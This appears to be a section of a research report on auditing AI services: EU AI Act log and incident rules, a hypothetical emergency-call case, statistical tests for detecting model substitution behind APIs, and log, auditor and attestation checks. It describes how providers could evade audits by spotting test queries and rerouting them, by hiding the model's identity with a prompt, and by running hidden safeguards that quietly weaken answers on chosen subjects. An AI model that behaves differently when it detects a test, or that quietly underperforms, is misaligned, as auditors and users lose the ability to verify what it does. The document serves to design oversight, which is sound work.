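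activeMind.legal's *Article 19* page reproduces the rule that providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both articles allow other laws, particularly on data protection, to set a different period. An applicant who sues a year after a rejection may find that the logs have gone.

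Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. They must report to the authorities within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for widespread infringements and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

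To preserve evidence, the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes", according to paragraph 6 on the European Commission's *Article 73* page. The paragraph doesn't require the provider to wait for their permission.

None of this applies yet, because July's delay also covers the logging rules. The new dates are December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73, on incident reporting, is in a different chapter from the rules that Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes as postponed, but Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, gives the same two dates for it.

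Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to document and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the obligations for general-purpose models apply from August 2025 and are enforced from August 2026.

### When an urgent fix destroys evidence

Suppose a high-risk tool ranks emergency calls. A privacy filter removes personal details before the model reads the transcript, and an update makes it remove patients' ages too. The model gives a 78-year-old with chest pain a low priority, and he dies. Engineers could restore the old filter in a minute, and another caller may die if they don't. But if they overwrite the faulty filter, investigators may never learn why the model ranked the call so low.

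It would be risky for the provider to argue that an emergency repair isn't an "investigation", because Article 73 includes corrective action in what the investigation must cover. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) also interprets "alteration" broadly. Its examples include software updates and configuration changes to the components involved, disabling monitoring tools, and modifying log files. It has no exception for urgent fixes.

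In most cases the provider can protect both the callers and the evidence. It can send the authorities a short notice, copy the faulty filter, its settings and the logs, stop automatic deletion, and then install the old filter as a new version. Investigators can replay the call on the saved copy with and without the age. These steps might take an hour if the provider has prepared for them, and staff can rank calls by hand in the meantime. Switching the tool off for that hour does not alter the evidence, but it could delay help for callers if staff are slower.

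Some faults are harder to preserve. A failure that occurs only under heavy traffic may not recur on a saved copy, and a supplier may change its model before anyone asks it not to. If people are in danger and there is no manual alternative, I think the provider should notify the authorities and make the fix, even if some evidence disappears. It should then record what it could not save. Paragraph 6 would not have helped if the provider had routinely replaced the faulty filter that morning, before anyone knew about the death, so the provider should keep old versions by default.

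### Testing which model an API serves

Outsiders who can't inspect the records can still test the system's answers. Many companies offer the same open model through their own endpoints (the addresses software sends requests to), and a company could save money by serving a smaller or compressed version instead.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this. The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the two sets of answers. The statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

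MMD = (average match within the reference answers) + (average match within the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two sets)

The match between two answers is the number of positions where they have the same token. Suppose the trusted copy answers "Berlin is rainy" and "Berlin is sunny", and the endpoint answers "Berlin looks rainy" and "Berlin looks sunny". Within each set, the answers match at two positions. Between the sets, they match at 1.5 on average, so the MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1. If both sets came from the same model, the MMD would be close to zero on average. The researchers simulated how much the MMD varies by chance and set the test to flag an honest endpoint at most 5% of the time.

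In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models, which means it typically caught them about three times in four. It caught every swap to a different model except between some Llama models, where it caught about 75%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial Llama endpoints from summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Compression or a faulty setting could also cause a difference, so the 11 endpoints had not necessarily swapped models, but some differed from Meta's version as much as a completely different model would.

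Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how a dishonest provider could evade such tests. It could send only some requests to the cheaper model, or recognise well-known test questions and answer those with the real one. Asking the model its name doesn't help much, because a hidden instruction can tell it to give a different one. They also found that the MMD test caught compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also warns that providers can recognise specially constructed queries and reroute them.

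Honest providers cause difficulties too, since they use different temperatures, system prompts and penalties for repetition. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate these settings from real substitution. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising each answer is to it:

z = Σ_t (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ_t σ_t²)

Here s_t is the surprise at token t (minus the logarithm of its probability), H_t is the average surprise under the model's predicted distribution at that point, and σ_t² is the variance. An unusual temperature shifts all the scores together, so the test first finds the temperature at which they centre on zero. It then counts the answers whose z is still above 3. A substitute model tends to produce more such answers.

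Another approach works for closed models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model many times to choose a number, letter or colour. Models differ in which answers they choose most often, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. The researchers calculate a p-value for each question (how often chance alone would produce such a large difference) and combine the p-values using a method that gives most weight to the smallest. With equal weights, four p-values of 0.5 and one of 0.001 combine to about 0.005, so a single question can be enough to reveal a difference.

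| Test | Requests per audit | What the auditor needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250 | Answers from a trusted copy | 77.4% median power against compression and watermarks |
| API-TAIL | 200 | The model's weights | At least 69% power against 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | Access to a trusted endpoint | High detection rates for full swaps, across 240 pairs of models |

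API-TAIL wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. TokenRhythm calibrated adapted versions of the MMD test and the rank-based test for the same range of honest settings. Neither caught any 10% substitution in the main comparisons. The company has an interest in that result, but it also reports API-TAIL's failures. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous Qwen release, API-TAIL never caught 10% substitution and caught 25% substitution only 7% of the time. Miao and colleagues' test can also flag an honest endpoint just because its system prompt is different.

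Some resellers do seem to substitute models. *KBF* (2026), which tests models at the limits of their knowledge, flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms as inconsistent with the official ones. Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial APIs, cautions that a pass on the sampled questions doesn't certify that an endpoint is faithful.

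### Why rare interventions escape these tests

These methods look for a difference in an endpoint's overall behaviour, but many safeguards change only a few requests. Anthropic expected its hidden Fable 5 safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. If an auditor could send n requests drawn at random from that traffic, the chance of including at least one affected request would be

1 − (1 − 0.0003)^n

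For a 95% chance she would need about 10,000 requests. With the 200 in an API-TAIL audit, the chance is under 6%.

An auditor also needs far more requests to detect the weakening than to include an affected request in her sample. Suppose again that the model solves 80% of problems normally and 50% when weakened. Over all traffic, its success rate falls from 80% to 79.991%. Even if the auditor knew the normal rate exactly, she would need about 120 million requests to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

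Outsiders need far fewer requests to detect a safeguard if they know which subject it restricts. If it affects 30% of requests about training large models, the success rate on those requests falls to 71%, and about 120 requests would be enough to detect the drop. This is a practical reason to publish the rule even if the exact trigger stays secret.

An outsider usually can't sample real traffic, though, and her own questions may never trigger the safeguard. A classifier for detecting AI development wouldn't flag a request to choose a colour, however often she repeated it. Miao and colleagues note that routing can depend on the prompt, but their estimate of the substituted share assumes that it doesn't. Routing may also depend on the account, so an auditor with a new account may be treated differently from a large laboratory.

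She also needs something to compare the answers with. If she is testing a reseller of Claude, she can use Anthropic's own API. That doesn't work if she suspects Anthropic itself, because the API is then the system under suspicion and nobody outside the company has the weights. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing an API's answers with its own earlier ones, which can reveal a change but not a safeguard that has been there since launch.

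### Logs, embedded auditors and hardware attestation

Detecting rare interventions depends on access to the operator's systems or records. The operator can provide this by publishing its logs, letting an outside auditor work inside the company, or using hardware that proves which software ran.

| | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported logs with outside fingerprints | That nobody has changed the records since | False entries and missing ones |
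| Embedded auditor | Which safeguards run, how often and with what effect | Systems the auditor can't access; problems she is reluctant to report |
| Hardware attestation | That an approved program ran on a particular machine | Changes before or after that program; faults in the program itself |

An accurate log makes rare interventions easy to find. If a safeguard intervenes in 0.03% of requests, a million requests produce about 300 entries, which one person could read in a few days. To check for missing entries, an embedded auditor can secretly send requests that she knows will trigger the safeguard and look for them in the log. If the log omits 5% of interventions at random, the chance that 100 such requests all appear is only 0.6%. She must use accounts that the operator can't recognise as hers. Her access and perhaps her pay depend on the operator, so she also needs a contract that lets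 her report what she finds.

Hardware attestation relies less on anyone's honesty. A protected part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the chip. The user checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with one that an auditor has approved. Cai and colleagues consider this approach promising, but it requires particular hardware and the provider's cooperation. Cryptographic proofs that a computation was correct could avoid the need for special hardware, but they are still very slow for large models.

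Attestation covers only what runs inside the protected environment. If the travel company rewrites a question before sending it, the supplier's attestation remains valid even though the model answers the wrong question. The attestation is also valid if the approved program contains hidden steering, so the auditor has to read the code before approving it. Every new classifier changes the fingerprint, so an urgent fix has to wait for approval or run unapproved for a while.

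Attestation is most useful when the approved program both applies the intervention and writes the signed record. The operator then can't make the program skip an entry without changing the program's fingerprint, and deleting an entry later leaves a visible gap in the chain. This comes closest to proving that a record was complete when it was written, but only for interventions inside the protected environment. Someone still has to inspect the system for interventions that happen elsewhere.
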